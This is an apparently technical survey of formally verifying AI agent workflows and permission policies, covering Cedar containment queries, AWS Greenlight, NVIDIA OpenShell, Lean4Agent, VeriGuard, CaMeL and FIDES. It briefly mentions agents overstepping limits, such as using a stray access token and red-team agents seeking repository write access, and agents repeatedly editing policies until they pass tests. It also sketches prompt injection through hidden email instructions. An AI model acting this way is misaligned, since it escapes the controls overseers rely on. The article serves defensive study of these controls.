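Bug reports give a better idea of what goes wrong in practice. Chen and colleagues collected 861 reports from 13 open-source frameworks and classified 783 as workflow bugs. Only about a quarter of these were visible in the shape of the graph. The rest depended on how a step behaves. For example, an identity check and a fraud check might run in parallel and write their results to the same field, so that one overwrites the other. The shape of the graph doesn't reveal this error, so a checker can detect it only with information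 about how the framework merges the two results.

APSIS therefore adds labels for such behaviour to the graph and searches it for twelve bug patterns. The team tested it on 135 faulty workflows from the reports, each paired with its corrected version. All 135 had passed their frameworks' own validation. APSIS flagged 84% of them, and 91% of the workflows it flagged were faulty. It took a median of 0.7 seconds per workflow. Three language models given the same task, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, caught 77% to 88% of the faulty workflows but also flagged about half or more of the corrected ones.

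The 84% probably overstates APSIS's performance, because the team kept only bugs that show up in the static graph. But APSIS also found 36 unknown bugs in 21 public repositories, and the maintainers confirmed or fixed all of them. One, in an OpenAI workshop repository, let the final revision of a text go out without passing through the reviewer, which is the same type of error as the refund agent's shortcut.

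APSIS checks for known kinds of mistake, so a clean result does not prove that any particular rule holds. The paired search can prove this, but only for the events in the graph. A developer could reasonably use both, because even if R1 holds on every path, a parallel step could still overwrite the result of the identity check.

### AgentVerify

A workflow graph can also include memory and approvals. *AgentVerify* (2026) treats the language model as an unpredictable component inside a finite-state machine with about 120 states, each of which records an operation and the resource it uses. The paper provides 23 rule templates in temporal logic: six for memory, seven for tool calls, five for outside skills and services, and five for interactions with people. Examples include "writes to memory never contain personal data", "only listed tools may run" and "a high-risk tool needs prior approval".

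Some of these templates would be hard to apply. One forbids deceptive answers, but nothing in the machine can establish whether an answer is deceptive. Another requires a person to confirm every critical action within k steps after it occurs, so a run that deletes a database and gets confirmation afterwards satisfies it.

*AgentVerify* did not test design-time proof either, although Dantas and colleagues list the system under checks made before execution. An agent built on GPT-4-turbo, a 2023 model, ran through 15 invented scenarios, and the checker examined the recorded traces afterwards. This is far easier than checking every path, because a recorded trace has no branches. The checker was 86.67% accurate. Testing simple conditions before and after each action, without temporal logic, was 80% accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant. A version that monitored events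 live scored only 6.67%, because many violations were spread over more steps than its time limit covered. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether model checking a workflow before deployment would catch more mistakes than simpler methods.

### Parallel steps and state explosion

Computer scientists have checked business workflows, such as the handling of insurance claims, for decades. They often model them as Petri nets, in which tokens mark the places that a case has reached, and each task takes tokens from some places and puts tokens in others. When work splits into two parallel branches, each branch gets its own token. The standard test, soundness, requires that every case can finish, that no work is left over when it does, and that every task can occur in some case. Agentproof's checks for unreachable exits and dead ends closely resemble this test. According to Chen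 and colleagues, the main difference between the two kinds of workflow is that the designer of a business process usually fixes the possible next steps and the conditions for leaving a loop, whereas an agent's workflow may leave both to the language model.

Tracking tokens reveals violations that a search along single paths can miss. Suppose a workflow splits into two parallel branches and each contains `issue_refund`. Every path through the graph includes one refund, so a path search finds no violation of R3. But a real run takes both branches and refunds the customer twice. Agentproof's graphs can contain parallel edges, but its proof defines a run as a single path, so the proof does not cover this case.

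A checker that tracks all the branches together avoids the error, but the number of states grows quickly as branches are added, a problem known as state explosion. If each branch has four possible positions, three branches have 4³ = 64 combinations and ten have 4¹⁰, or more than a million. Each extra yes-or-no fact also doubles the number of states, and the refund agent's four facts already gave 16.

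The number of states also multiplies if a checker combines rules into one automaton. Ten rules with three states each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combined states, and up to 472,392 node-state pairs on the refund agent's eight-node graph. Checking the rules one at a time needs at most 240 pairs and proves the same thing, since all ten hold if each one does. Agentproof builds the combined automaton when a developer joins rules with "and", so writing them as separate rules takes less computation.

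Dantas and colleagues report that existing verified systems handle tasks of 5 to 30 actions and that state explosion prevents exhaustive checks of longer ones. For a fixed graph, the checker's work grows with the number of facts and parallel branches it must track. Length alone does not add to that work, because going around a loop a thousand times produces no new pairs. Developers can leave out facts that seem irrelevant to a rule, as the refund graph leaves out the sum, but the check may then report violations that cannot happen.

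### Agents without a fixed graph

The main objection to checking the workflow graph before deployment is that most deployed agents do not have a fixed graph. Dantas and colleagues point out that such agents decide what to do next based on what they find, so there is no complete plan to check in advance.

Developers can still draw an open loop as a graph, with one model node and edges to and from each tool. But the paired search then finds only what the 16-state check found, which is that the model can issue a refund as its first call. Once a gate prevents that, the proof of R1 depends almost entirely on the gate rather than the graph.

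Graph checking is more useful for mixed designs. The shop could let the model talk to customers and look up orders in any sequence but keep `issue_refund` inside a fixed sub-workflow that starts with `verify_identity`. The search then has to cover only the sub-workflow, and its proof of R1 holds however the rest of the conversation goes, provided the open part of the agent has no other way to issue a refund. The stray access token in the PocketOS case was an unplanned route of this kind.

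A graph can also change during a run, since some frameworks let a program add agents or alter the permitted transitions. A proof about the old graph then no longer applies. Xavier and colleagues suggest either making the workflow unchangeable or checking it again after every change, though they leave automatic re-checking to future work. Speed should not be a problem for small graphs, since extraction took less than a fifth of a millisecond in three case studies with 6 to 13 nodes.

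A repeated check can still give the wrong answer if it starts from the beginning of the new graph. Suppose the agent has already refunded an order when its program switches to a different workflow with a single `issue_refund` step. A fresh check of R3 finds at most one refund on any path and reports no violation, but the customer can now be refunded twice. The check has to start from the current step and the current state of the automaton, which here records that the shop has already paid. Some program must therefore update the automaton throughout the run, and that program could also use it to check live events.

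## Proving what a permission policy allows

An agent in an open loop relies on its gate, which can only be as good as the policy it enforces. So far, the refund agent's policy has had three conditions on one tool. A company with many agents and tools needs far more rules, which several people edit and language models increasingly draft. Before a new version of the policy takes effect, software can prove what that version would let an agent do.

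Proving what a policy allows is feasible because a policy is much simpler than a language model. It may fit on a page, and unlike a language model, it always gives the same answer to the same request. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses the Compact Proofs project, which tried to prove facts about neural networks directly. On a toy problem with toy models, the computation needed for a proof grew almost with the cube of the model's width (the length of the lists of numbers that pass between its layers). Doubling the width would require nearly eight times as much computation. The post describes this whole approach as a nonstarter.

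The language the rules are written in matters as much as their length. A rule written in Python could loop forever or read a file that another program has just changed, and no checker can determine what every Python program will do. Policy languages leave out the features that cause these problems.

### Cedar and denial by default

Mondl and colleagues translated their clinical policy into Cedar, a language from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Cedar has no loops and keeps no state, so every decision finishes, and in common cases the time it takes grows only in proportion to the size of the input, according to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*.

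Cedar denies every request unless a `permit` rule matches it and no `forbid` rule does. Let `P1`, `P2` and so on stand for the conditions of the `permit` rules, and `F1`, `F2` and so on for those of the `forbid` rules. With `∨` for "or" and `∧` for "and", Cedar allows a request exactly when this formula is true:

`(P1 ∨ P2 ∨ …) ∧ ¬(F1 ∨ F2 ∨ …)`

The order of the rules makes no difference. If nobody has written a `permit` for a tool, the first bracket is false and the tool stays blocked. Forgetting a tool therefore does no harm, but the shop can still cause harm by allowing a tool too freely.

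Suppose the shop wants to treat its gold customers better, and someone adds a second rule to the refund policy. Leaving out the identity check, which both rules would need, the draft looks like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.amount <= 100 };

permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { principal.tier == "gold" && context.amount <= 1000 };
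```

The first rule lets the agent refund anyone up to $100. The second lets it refund gold customers up to $1,000, although R2 requires a manager's approval above $100. A careful reader would notice the conflict here, but might miss it in a policy with two hundred rules.

### The containment query

Software can find the problem by searching for a request that the draft allows and R2 forbids. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) calls this kind of search a containment query, because it tests whether a second policy allows everything that the first allows.

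Let `a` be the amount of the refund in dollars. Let `g` mean that the customer has gold status and `m` that a manager has approved the refund. The two policies and the query are then:

- The draft allows: `(a ≤ 100) ∨ (g ∧ a ≤ 1000)`
- R2 allows: `(a ≤ 100) ∨ m`
- Query: `[(a ≤ 100) ∨ (g ∧ a ≤ 1000)] ∧ (a > 100) ∧ ¬m`

The first half of the query is the draft, and the second half is the opposite of R2. A program called an SMT solver, such as the widely used Z3, decides whether any values of `a`, `g` and `m` make the whole formula true. SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories", where the theories cover subjects such as arithmetic.

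The solver divides the work into logic and arithmetic. It first treats each comparison as a yes-or-no fact and looks for a combination that satisfies the formula. The second half of the formula requires `a > 100`, which rules out `a ≤ 100`, so only the gold rule can allow the request. That means the customer is gold, the amount is at most $1,000 and there is no approval. The solver then looks for a number above 100 and no greater than 1,000, such as 101. The result is a counterexample in which the agent refunds a gold customer $101 without asking a manager.

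To repair the draft, the shop can add the condition `context.manager_approved` to the gold rule. The first rule still requires `a ≤ 100`, which contradicts `a > 100`, and the gold rule now requires `m`, which contradicts `¬m`. No values can satisfy the query, which proves that R2 permits every refund the draft permits. The proof covers every amount and every customer, whereas a test might try refunds of $50, $101 and $1,000. The solver reaches the proof without trying the amounts one by one.

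The shop could also write R2 itself as a `forbid` rule against refunds above $100 without approval. Because `forbid` always overrides `permit`, no `permit` added later could break R2. The query would still be useful, since an edit might delete or weaken the `forbid` rule. However, it would not reveal that the draft's gold rule is misleading. With the `forbid` in place, the gold rule could not break R2, but staff who read it might promise customers refunds that the gate then blocks.

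Running the query in both directions shows how a new version of a policy differs from the old one.

| Does the new version allow a request the old one denied? | Does the old version allow a request the new one denies? | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | None; the two are equivalent |
| Yes | No | More permissive |
| No | Yes | Less permissive |
| Yes | Yes | Looser in some cases and stricter in others |

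This comparison is useful because people easily misjudge edits. In one of AWS's examples, a rule gives a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items, unless they include limited-edition products. An edit narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The new rule is longer and looks stricter, but it gives the discount to an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule refused. Cedar's analysis tool reports that the new version is more permissive for discounts and equivalent for refunds.

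A containment query checks one request at a time, so it cannot detect ten $100 refunds for the same order, each of which satisfies R2.

### AgentCore Policy and Greenlight

In December 2025, AWS announced Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a feature of its service for running agents. The feature works in AgentCore's gateway, a program between the agent and the remote tools it calls. The gateway checks each call against a set of Cedar rules and blocks any call the rules do not permit.

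When an administrator attaches a set of rules to the gateway, AWS's software analyses the whole set and rejects it if it finds certain logical errors. In one of AWS's examples, a refund rule requires the customer to be both gold and platinum, so it can never permit anything. In another, a rule permits discounts on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, so it applies to every order. The software also checks for conflicts between rules. For example, if one rule permits refunds below $100 to gold customers and another forbids refunds below $500 to gold and platinum customers, the first has no effect.

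The shop's draft gold rule would probably pass all of these checks, because it permits some refunds and not others, and it contradicts no other rule in the set. Only a comparison with R2 would reveal the mistake, and someone would first have to write R2 as a policy too. AWS provides policy comparison in a separate, open-source command-line tool.

A proof about a Cedar rule also takes the facts in each request as given, and some of those facts come from the language model. In AWS's discount example, the customer's tier comes from a signed identity token, which the model cannot alter, but the model supplies the quantity and product types when it writes the tool call. In another example, a rule forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, which it reads from the tool call. If the agent gives a recent date for an old order, Cedar applies the rule correctly and doesn't block the refund.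 To prevent this, the shop would need `issue_refund` to look up the order in its own records. A false amount would matter less, because the tool pays whatever amount the call contains.

AWS states that Cedar gives identical requests the same decision regardless of the state of the system. This is true only if the current time counts as part of the request. The 90-day rule in the same example compares the order date with the current time, so an otherwise identical request that passes today may fail tomorrow.

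When an agent requests its list of tools, AgentCore's gateway also omits any that the policy would always deny. This mostly saves the agent from wasting time on them, and the protection comes from denying the calls. AWS argues that a model cannot attempt to call a tool it doesn't know exists, but a model could guess a name as obvious as `issue_refund`, and the gateway would still deny the call.

In December 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, the product Garman was launching in the speech about error rates. It adds a way to write and maintain the rules. Like AgentCore Policy, it denies everything by default, in this case both tools and network destinations. A team chooses which connections to allow and supplies material such as procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls, and a language model drafts rules from it. Greenlight then flags conflicts between rules and looks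 for paths to resources outside the agent's approved access, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*. For example, an agent that cannot read payroll records itself might be able to call a reporting tool that can.

Before accepting a change, the team sees which scenarios and recorded calls it would block. Like any replay of recorded runs, this check should expose overly strict rules more reliably than lax ones. Approved rules go to the AgentCore gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox (a closed environment for running an agent). After deployment, Greenlight can propose further changes based on the agent's recent activity, and people again decide whether to accept them.

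Help Net Security reports that the agent cannot change or bypass the rules because they are enforced outside it. That holds only for actions that pass through the gateway or stay within the sandbox, and AWS's own description of AgentCore Policy covers only tool traffic routed through the gateway. In the PocketOS case, Greenlight's network controls could have blocked the agent's direct request to Railway only if the agent had been running in a sandbox that enforced them. Support for multi-agent systems is still to come.

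AWS's language about these products is sometimes stronger than the proofs justify. The article on Cedar argues that organisations need "mathematical certainty that their policies will behave as intended". In Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, Byron Cook, who leads the company's automated reasoning group, and Shawn Bice, its vice-president for AI services, write that testing checks the cases somebody thought of, whereas proof "shows with certainty". But a solver works from the policy as written and can't check whether it matches what its author intended. A proof that the shop's draft allows gold customers $1,000 would be sound, because that is what the draft's two rules specify.

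AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) is more careful. It covers a related product, which uses formal logic to check a language model's answers, and warns that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer defines the policy. Oracle's *From AI assistance to governed AI action* states the limits even more clearly. It uses "formal policy verification" to mean checking an agent's planned actions against formal rules, and adds that this does not prove the AI model or the whole system correct.

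### Google's verifier for CEL

A company may already keep its rules in another language, such as Google's Common Expression Language (CEL), which is even more restricted than Cedar in some ways. CEL supports only simple expressions, and authors can't define their own variables, functions or modules, though a format called *CEL Policy* lets developers combine expressions into larger policies. Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers, can use CEL expressions to control which changes it accepts.

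In August 2026, Google released a verifier that translates CEL into formulas for Z3. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) describes three kinds of check. The simplest tests whether an expression is true for every input. One engineer wrote a rule assuming that every request uses a port number either up to 80 or above 1024. (A port number identifies the program that should receive a message.) The verifier finds a counterexample, port 81.

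Another check tests whether two expressions always give the same result, which is useful after someone simplifies a rule. In Google's example, the original rule allows ports 80 and 443 only in production (the live system). An agent shortens it to `is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443`. CEL applies `&&` ("and") before `||` ("or"), so the new rule allows port 443 everywhere. The verifier reports port 443 outside production as the failing case. Putting brackets around the two port conditions together makes the expressions equivalent.

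To check a whole policy, a developer writes assumptions and assertions, and the verifier proves that the assertions hold whenever the assumptions do. The shop could assume a refund above $100 with no manager's approval and assert that the policy denies it. Z3 would then look for a request that meets the assumptions but isn't denied, which is the containment query again. Google's example is a policy for admitting programs to a production system, which is supposed to require either an administrator or an approval. An earlier condition admits any program with special privileges, so the verifier finds a privileged program that gets into production with neither.

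Google promises that every violation the verifier reports is real. To keep this promise, the verifier can return "Inconclusive" instead of "Verified" or "Violated". Suppose the shop's policy calls a custom function, `fraud_score`, that Z3 has no formula for. The solver could use a score that the real function never returns and report a false violation. The verifier returns "Inconclusive" in such cases, and this result does not fail the automated checks that run before a release. A team that wants a proof therefore has to require "Verified" and look into every inconclusive result.

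The verifier also limits how deeply it searches nested data, such as lists inside lists, because an unlimited search might never finish. Developers can raise the limit, but the search then takes more computing time and still cannot rule out a difference that appears only beyond the new limit. Refund rules rarely contain nested data, so the limit matters more for complicated configuration files.

Google's verifier checks a policy while someone writes or changes it. Unlike AgentCore Policy, it does not block anything itself, so another program has to apply the policy to each request. The proof is useful for an agent only if that program uses the same version of the policy and supplies accurate facts.

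### When agents ask for more access

Google's main argument for its verifier is that AI agents now write and deploy policies themselves. An agent can keep changing a policy until it passes the existing tests, even if the result is wrong for other inputs. Suppose the shop tests whether its refund rules allow gold customers a $50 refund and block a $5,000 one. The faulty draft passes both tests. A containment query has no fixed list of examples to fit, so a draft passes only if it stays within the limit.

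Agents also ask for wider permissions in the middle of a task. A coding agent may be hours into its work when it needs to download a package from a site its policy blocks. If a person has to approve each request, the agent waits, and the person may start approving requests without reading them, which AWS calls approval fatigue. Granting every request would make the policy pointless, especially because a web page or file the agent reads can contain hidden instructions to ask for more access.

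The chipmaker NVIDIA has built a policy prover for this situation. It belongs to OpenShell, open-source software for running agents, which NVIDIA (2026) divides into four components:

- The sandbox isolates the agent and restricts its use of files and processes.
- The supervisor runs outside the sandbox, checks outgoing requests against the policy and controls access to credentials.
- The gateway manages the sandboxes and their policies.
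- The policy prover checks that a policy stays within a ceiling set by the organisation.

The ceiling has the same role as R2 in the shop's query. An organisation might set a ceiling that lets its agents read from a code repository but never write to it. The prover can search for a request that a proposed policy allows and the ceiling forbids. The variables describe properties of the request, such as its destination and whether it reads or writes. Watson traces this use of solvers to AWS's proofs about access policies for its cloud services.

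NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes how an agent requests a change to its network rules. After OpenShell denies a request, the agent reads the current policy and submits one or more narrow additions. The gateway stores them as drafts, and a developer approves or rejects them from outside the sandbox. After approval, OpenShell loads the new rule into the running sandbox and the agent can retry the action once. After a rejection, the agent receives a reason and a validation result, so it can revise the proposal or stop.

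Automatic proofs can let routine policy changes go through without a developer's review. In a code change proposed in May 2026, OpenShell collaborator zredlined (2026) described a gateway that merges a proposed rule with the existing policy and runs the prover on the difference. If the prover reports no new findings, the gateway approves the change in about a second. Otherwise, the proposal goes to a human reviewer with the prover's evidence, and the agent waits without using any language-model tokens.

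Comparing a new policy with the existing one protects less than a fixed ceiling if the comparison tolerates small increases. Suppose the refund agent can request higher limits, starting from $100, and the shop automatically accepts any increase of up to $10. After 90 requests, the agent could refund $1,000 without approval. A check against R2 would reject the first increase to $110, and every repeat of that request, provided the agent cannot edit the ceiling.

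Even a correct ceiling can permit a harmful combination of requests. If it allows an agent to read customer records and to post on a public website, the agent could publish the records. Each request lies within the ceiling, so a containment query reports no violation. Enforcing a rule against this requires tracking the data from one call to the next.

Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* describes an NVIDIA test of OpenShell in which challenger agents tried to obtain write access to a protected GitHub repository. The test consisted of ten 30-minute sessions and two two-hour sessions. Over those nine hours, an AI reviewer made 416 decisions and mistakenly approved one malformed proposal that contained write authority. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository.

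Biometric Update attributes the rejection to OpenShell but doesn't say which component rejected the policy. The supervisor seems unlikely to have done so, because it checks outgoing requests and this policy never governed any. The policy prover could have found that the policy exceeded its ceiling. An ordinary format check could also have rejected it, and the word "malformed" makes this quite plausible. The experiment therefore supports putting a deterministic check after an AI reviewer, but it is weak evidence that the check needs to be a formal proof. A well-formed proposal with the same write authority would have tested the prover better, because a format check would have let it through.

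## Verifying plans and generated code before they run

If an agent writes out a plan or a program for each task, software can check all the steps together before the agent takes any of them, which a containment query can't do. Developers prepare the checker and its rules in advance.

### Step contracts

One way to check a plan is to give each step a contract. The contract has a precondition, which must hold before the step, and a postcondition, which holds after it. Logicians write this as `{P} step {Q}`, known as a Hoare triple. If P is true when the step starts, Q is true when it ends. Suppose the refund agent plans to refund a $60 order in three steps:

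| Step | Must hold before | Holds after |
|---|---|---|
| `look_up_order` | The agent has an order number | The agent has the order record, which shows no earlier refund |
| `verify_identity` | The agent has the order record | The customer owns the order |
| `issue_refund` | The customer owns the order, and the shop has not refunded it | The shop has refunded the order |

The checker goes through the plan step by step, keeping a list of established facts. At the start, the list contains only the order number. The lookup adds the order record and the fact that the order hasn't already been refunded, and the identity check adds the fact that the customer owns the order. Both preconditions of `issue_refund` are then on the list, so the plan passes this check.

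If the plan leaves out `verify_identity`, ownership isn't on the list when the checker reaches `issue_refund`. The checker rejects the plan and reports the step and the missing fact. Contracts can also enforce R3. A refund removes "not refunded" from the list, so a second `issue_refund` in the same plan would fail.

An identity check can fail, so its postcondition should apply only when the check passes. A plan that calls `verify_identity` but ignores the result therefore also breaks the chain of pre- and postconditions. The search of the fixed workflow graph missed that mistake because the graph recorded only tool names. When two branches of a plan rejoin, the checker keeps only the facts that hold on both.

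All of this assumes that the contracts are true. `verify_identity` is ordinary code, so developers can test it or prove properties of it. But if the language model reads a complaint and decides whether it justifies a refund, there is no such code to examine, so that step's postcondition is an assumption about the model.

### What Lean4Agent proves and what it assumes

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies contracts to whole workflows. It uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. The workflow is a file that lists each step, its English instruction, and the variables it reads and writes. A language model reads the instructions and annotates the steps with preconditions and postconditions, which the system expresses in Lean.

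Lean first checks the structure, for example that no step reads a variable that nothing has written. It then checks the contracts, meaning that earlier steps guarantee what each step requires. In one workflow for repairing software, a step called `verify_fix` needed evidence from the step that wrote the fix, but every step ran without access to the earlier conversation and nothing passed the full evidence on. The contract check found this gap after the workflow's own format checker had accepted the file.

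The proof depends on an assumption, called *LLMExec*, that if a step's preconditions hold, the language model can carry out the step so that its postconditions hold. The formula requires only that such an outcome exists. A workflow that passes is consistent with its contracts and could succeed, but the proof doesn't cover runs in which the model does a step badly. The shop would still need a gate for a rule like R1, which must hold in every run.

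Lean4Agent handles bad runs by separately checking whether each step's postconditions held in the trace, or trajectory. Lean evaluates the conditions it can compute, Python programs check others, and a language model judges those written only in English. In the study, 158 of the 1,460 annotated conditions needed a language model's judgment. In one run, GPT-5.2 repaired a symptom of a bug in Django, a web framework, and the workflow accepted the fix although tests were still failing. The trajectory check traced the failure to the `verify_fix` step. After that step's instructions were revised, the next run solved the problem.

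To measure the effect, the team had Claude Opus 4.6 write candidate workflows. For each of two benchmarks, they picked three workflows that passed the contract check and three that failed, and ran them with five language models. On 50 hard software bugs, the passing workflows solved 58% and the failing ones 43%. On 100 questions about AI papers, the scores were 37% and 28%. With only three workflows on each side, one unusually good or bad workflow could account for much of the difference.

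The repairs are better evidence, although they involve only two workflows. After the team fixed the missing context in one failing software workflow, GPT-5.2's score rose from 52% to 62% and GLM-5's from 48% to 60%. Repairing a workflow for the paper questions raised GLM-5's score from 22% to 43%. GPT-5.5, when asked to judge quality, did not find the same faults and gave the three failing software workflows a higher average score than the three that passed.

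A manual review found errors in 36 of the 1,460 annotations, and correcting them changed no verdict. But nearly all the errors made a condition too permissive, which is the dangerous kind of error in a safety rule. The benchmarks also measured task completion, so the scores don't show whether passing workflows break fewer rules.

### VeriGuard's policy function

A contract can also apply to a single piece of generated code. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a policy function, a short program that allows or denies an agent's actions. It separates the slow step of proving the function correct from the quick step of running it.

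The offline stage starts with a request in English, such as R2, and a description of the agent. A language model drafts the function and a contract for it. For R2, the function might be:

```
def allow_refund(amount, manager_approved):
    return amount <= 100 or manager_approved
```

The function's contract would require it to answer "no" whenever the amount is above $100 and no manager has approved. VeriGuard asks the user about any ambiguities it finds in the request, or picks the most likely interpretation if no user is available. It then writes and runs ordinary tests. After that, the program verifier Nagini tries to prove that the function meets the contract for every possible input. If the proof fails, VeriGuard returns the error to the language model, which revises the code.

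At run time, VeriGuard intercepts each action and runs the finished function without repeating the proof. The function needs values for `amount` and `manager_approved`, which a language model extracted from the agent's text in the experiments. If a customer writes "your manager already approved this" and the model sets `manager_approved` to true, the function allows the refund. As with a Cedar rule, the proof does not establish that these values are correct. Reading the amount from the tool call and the approval from the shop's own records would avoid the problem and remove a call to a language model.

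On Agent Security Bench, a set of simulated attacks, between 50% and 64% of attacks succeeded against four undefended models. VeriGuard reduced the success rate to zero for all four, as did a simpler defence that gave a language model the same information and asked it whether each action complied with the policy. But agents using VeriGuard finished more of their legitimate tasks, averaging 57% to 85% depending on the model, compared with 40% to 68% under the simpler defence.

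The formal proof probably contributed little to these results. In a test that added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, the first draft of the policy cut the attack success rate from about 54% to 10%, and clarification and testing brought it to zero before the proof step was added. A proof can rule out errors on inputs that no benchmark contains, but this experiment couldn't detect that benefit. On another benchmark of web-browsing rules, VeriGuard missed 1% of the forbidden actions with two of three models. Miculicich and colleagues warn that the language model can also write the wrong contract, so a person has to check it.

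The results also depended on how VeriGuard responded to a violation. Ending the whole task stopped every attack, but the agent finished none of its tasks. When VeriGuard only told the agent about the violation and asked for a new plan, 11.9% of attacks succeeded. Blocking the tool call and asking for a new plan stopped every attack, and the agent finished 63% of its tasks.

### Turning an English plan into a state graph

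Many agents write their plans in English, which a model checker can't process. Ramani and colleagues used a language model to translate each plan into a state graph for the model checker NuSMV. True-or-false variables represented facts, each action had conditions and effects, and a counter kept the actions in order. NuSMV then checked the rule `F goal`, which means that the plan eventually reaches its goal.

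The test used planning problems from the PlanBench benchmark, and the system had to decide whether each plan was valid. GPT-5 achieved an F1 score of 96.3%. F1 combines the share of plans judged valid that are valid with the share of valid plans that the system recognises. The score leaves out the 6.87% of cases in which the system reached no verdict. Counting those as errors would lower the accuracy from 95.9% to about 89%.

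GPT-5 did better when it judged the plans itself, without the model checker. Its F1 score was 99.65%, it always reached a verdict, and it took 15 seconds instead of 47. The argument for still using the model checker is that people can inspect the graph and the proof.

Even a correct verdict is weak evidence that the graph matches the plan, because many wrong graphs can produce the same yes or no. Suppose the refund plan is valid and includes the identity check, but GPT-5 doesn't make the check a condition of `issue_refund`. The graph still reaches the goal, and the model checker correctly reports the plan as valid. With the same graph, it would also accept a plan without the check. GPT-5 could also have worked out the answer first and then written a graph that leads to it. Comparing graphs with their plans condition by condition would be a better test, but Ramani and colleagues did only a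 preliminary review of this kind.

### Plans written before the agent reads untrusted data

If the plan is already a program, ordinary software can build the graph without needing a language model to translate the plan. CaMeL, a design Google DeepMind published in 2025, has agents write such programs, mainly to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page.

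Suppose an employee tells the refund agent to handle the complaint in the latest email. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the design, a "privileged" language model sees only the employee's request and writes a program in restricted Python. For the refund, it might look like this:

```
email = read_latest_email()
number = extract("order number", email)
order = look_up_order(number)
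if verify_identity(order):
    issue_refund(order)
```

A second, "quarantined" model carries out `extract`, reading the email without access to tools. If the email contains a hidden instruction to refund ten other customers, the model may be fooled, but it can only return a value for `number`, so it can't add another call to `issue_refund`.

The attacker could still make it return the wrong order number. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it. A policy function checks these labels before each tool call. The shop could refuse any refund whose order number came from an email unless the sender's address matches the order. *SPA* (2026) notes that the guarantee from such detailed policies depends on people writing each tool's policy correctly and completely.

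*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that tracks data in a similar way but lets the agent choose its steps as it goes. FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Cem may read one document and Bob, Cem and Dee may read another, only Bob and Cem may read a summary of both.

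FIDES hides untrusted text in variables. The planning model receives a name such as `#email_0` and can pass it to a tool without the contents entering its context. If the model opens the variable, FIDES treats the model's whole context as untrusted and blocks consequential actions such as payments. A separate rule blocks messages to anyone who lacks permission to read the contents.

If the labels and policies are correct, these checks hold whatever the language model does. But they cover only direct flows of data. If the agent calls `ask_manager` only for customers with a fraud flag, anyone who can see the calls learns who has the flag, even though no message contains it. Preventing such leaks would mean blocking almost every visible action after the agent has read a secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive. The checks also do not stop an attacker's email from making the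 quarantined model write a false or empty summary.

Both systems trust the user, which is reasonable for an employee's assistant. In the shop's customer chat, though, the user is a customer. The shop would have to label the customer's messages as untrusted, and the agent could then do much less with them. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) make the related objection that a phishing message can trick an honest user into pasting an attacker's instructions into the prompt.

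### What the protection costs in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with simulated prompt injections. An ordinary agent fell for 152 injections. With policy checks, no real injection succeeded, either against FIDES or against an ordinary agent with labels added. The benefit of hiding text in variables was that FIDES could finish more tasks under the same checks:

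| Tasks completed without an attack | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75% | 70% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37% | 73% | 37.5% | 20% |
| FIDES with checks | 59% | 41% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four areas, the ordinary agent's completion rate fell from 84% to 42% when it had to obey the policies, and FIDES raised it to 50%. With a better model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks, but the two systems' tests used different set-ups, so this doesn't show that CaMeL is better.

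In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) consider such comparisons unfair to the secure agents. Real products often ask a person to approve each consequential action, but the undefended agent in these tests acts without asking. They therefore counted the tasks each agent could finish without human approval when every action that hadn't passed a policy check required it. With o3-mini, the ordinary agent finished 24% of tasks, FIDES finished 50%, and Prudentia, their extension of FIDES, finished 59%.

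Prudentia tells the planning model about the policies so the model can avoid opening untrusted text unnecessarily. Prudentia can also ask a person to vouch for a document once, so an email with ten tasks needs one approval instead of ten. That makes the one approval more important, because a person who overlooks a hidden instruction in the email also approves that instruction. The study assumed that reviewers would catch such attacks and did not test whether they would.

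Later tests on newer models mostly support the security results. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and another defence, DRIFT, with five models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. At most 6.4% of attacks succeeded against either defence, while 50.4% of the standard attacks succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of the remaining successes may be scoring errors, since Costa and colleagues found that AgentDojo had counted several blocked or permitted actions as successful attacks. Speed is a clearer weakness. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL was significantly slower than defences that only filter text or change the prompt.

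### Model checking the finished program

CaMeL checks its policies when the program calls a tool, so a plan can complete most of its steps before CaMeL blocks a forbidden last one. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the program before any tool runs. Ordinary software converts the program into a graph in which each statement becomes a state, each `if` becomes two branches, and each loop becomes an open choice between repeating and exiting. The model checker nuXmv then searches the graph for violations. If it finds one, the privileged model receives the counterexample and tries to repair the plan.

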